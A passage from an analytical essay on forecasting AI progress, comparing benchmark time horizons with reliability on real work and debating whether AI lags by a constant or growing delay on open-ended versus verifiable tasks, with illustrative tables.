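An agent can also be useful on tasks longer than its 80% horizon. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes 15 minutes. If the researcher tries the agent first and does the task by hand when it fails, the average time is about 1 hour 52 minutes, a saving of more than a third, even though the agent can't be left unsupervised. Naam's comparison is strong evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how much work an employer can hand over without checking, but weaker evidence about how much AI helps.

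### A growing chasm or a delay of two years

A forecaster can't tell from the gap's current size how it will change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and accurately, and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities.

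Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only "a couple of years behind" on tasks that are harder to check. He argues that tasks are checkable to different degrees, so the usual training methods still work on the harder-to-check ones but take longer. He also argues that models carry over skills from checkable work.

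Todd's best evidence is a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts score each argument, and researchers compare the models' scores with the experts'. Models have improved steadily since 2023 and would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if that trend continues. This fits METR's finding that models still score philosophical arguments worse than people do. Todd also cites a set of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 could complete none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 could complete about 16% in November.

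Todd's other examples are less convincing. Spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026, and books written at least partly by AI earn about 10% of book revenue, but people may buy more of something because it is cheap. A benchmark of research taste, the skill of choosing and designing good experiments, measures how little computing a model needs to reach a given result. That tests judgement, but only on problems where a computer can eventually check the outcome. Todd grants that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, which are among the skills a scientist needs most, may be improving more slowly than average.

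Naam's figures and Todd's are closer than they look. A 33-fold gap in time horizon is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months, AI at work is about 20 months behind AI on benchmarks, which is close to Todd's couple of years. Naam and Todd disagree mainly about the future, because Naam says the gap is growing every month.

The gap in scores between verifiable and open-ended tasks can also grow while the delay between them stays the same. The table shows a hypothetical case in which open-ended tasks always trail verifiable ones by two years, with scores calculated from the S-shaped curve that relates them to capability.

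| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on verifiable tasks | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Score on open-ended tasks | 1% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Gap (points) | 4 | 10 | 22 | 38 | 46 | 38 | 22 |

Until year 4, an observer would see a growing gap, and the scores would be consistent with Todd's view throughout. A forecaster has to measure the gap as a length of time to find out whether AI is falling further behind on open-ended work.

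Applying the same rough method to OpenAI's data gives a 50% horizon on its researchers' tasks of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That horizon doubled every five months, a little slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which supports Naam's claim that reliable performance has improved much more slowly. Neither rate is well established, because two results per month are too few to fit a curve precisely and the mix of tasks changed.

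The delay may grow, because developers can train models more cheaply on verifiable tasks. This depends largely on how much of the skill carries over to open-ended tasks. If training on mathematics improves a model's planning as much as its mathematics, the delay will stay about the same, but if only half the gain carries over, planning will fall further behind each year.

### Data that would settle the dispute

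To tell whether the delay between verifiable and open-ended tasks is constant, a forecaster would need the dates when AI reached several comparable levels on both. Suppose AI matches a new graduate, an experienced professional and a leading expert on verifiable tasks in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it reaches those levels on open-ended tasks in 2026, 2027 and 2028, the delay is a constant two years. If it reaches them in 2026, 2028 and 2030, the delay grows from two years to four. A forecaster who had only the dates for the first level couldn't tell these cases apart, because the delay at that level is two years in both.

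Researchers could get part of this record quickly by giving the same open-ended tasks to older and newer models and having experts score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. METR's evaluation-design task would suit this, because METR staff already judge the results. The judges would have to use the same standard for every model, since people who see better work each year may start to expect more. Even so, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

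Companies could help by tracking a fixed mix of tasks. Their reports would have to include uncertain outcomes and tasks shorter than 30 minutes, and people who know the work would have to estimate the human times. A forecaster could then compare how fast internal and benchmark horizons grow at the same success rate. As long as benchmark horizons keep doubling at the same pace, the delay is constant if the ratio stays near 33 and growing if the ratio keeps rising.

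### What the gap does to dates

A forecaster can add a constant delay to the date predicted from the benchmark, but if the delay grows, forecasts further ahead need a larger correction. For example, suppose the benchmark horizon is 6.6 hours at 80% success and doubles every four months, while the horizon on real work is 12 minutes and doubles every either four or eight months. The table shows how many months each horizon would take to reach a working week and a working year.

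| Length of task | Benchmark | Real work, same pace | Real work, half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 10 months | 31 months | 61 months |
| 2,000 hours | 33 months | 53 months | 106 months |

If real work improves at the same pace as the benchmark, it trails by about 20 months for both the working week and the working year. If it improves at half the pace, it trails by just over four years for the working week and about six for the working year. In the second case, a forecaster who measured today's delay as 20 months and added it to the benchmark date would predict the working year more than four years too early, even if the benchmark forecast was right.
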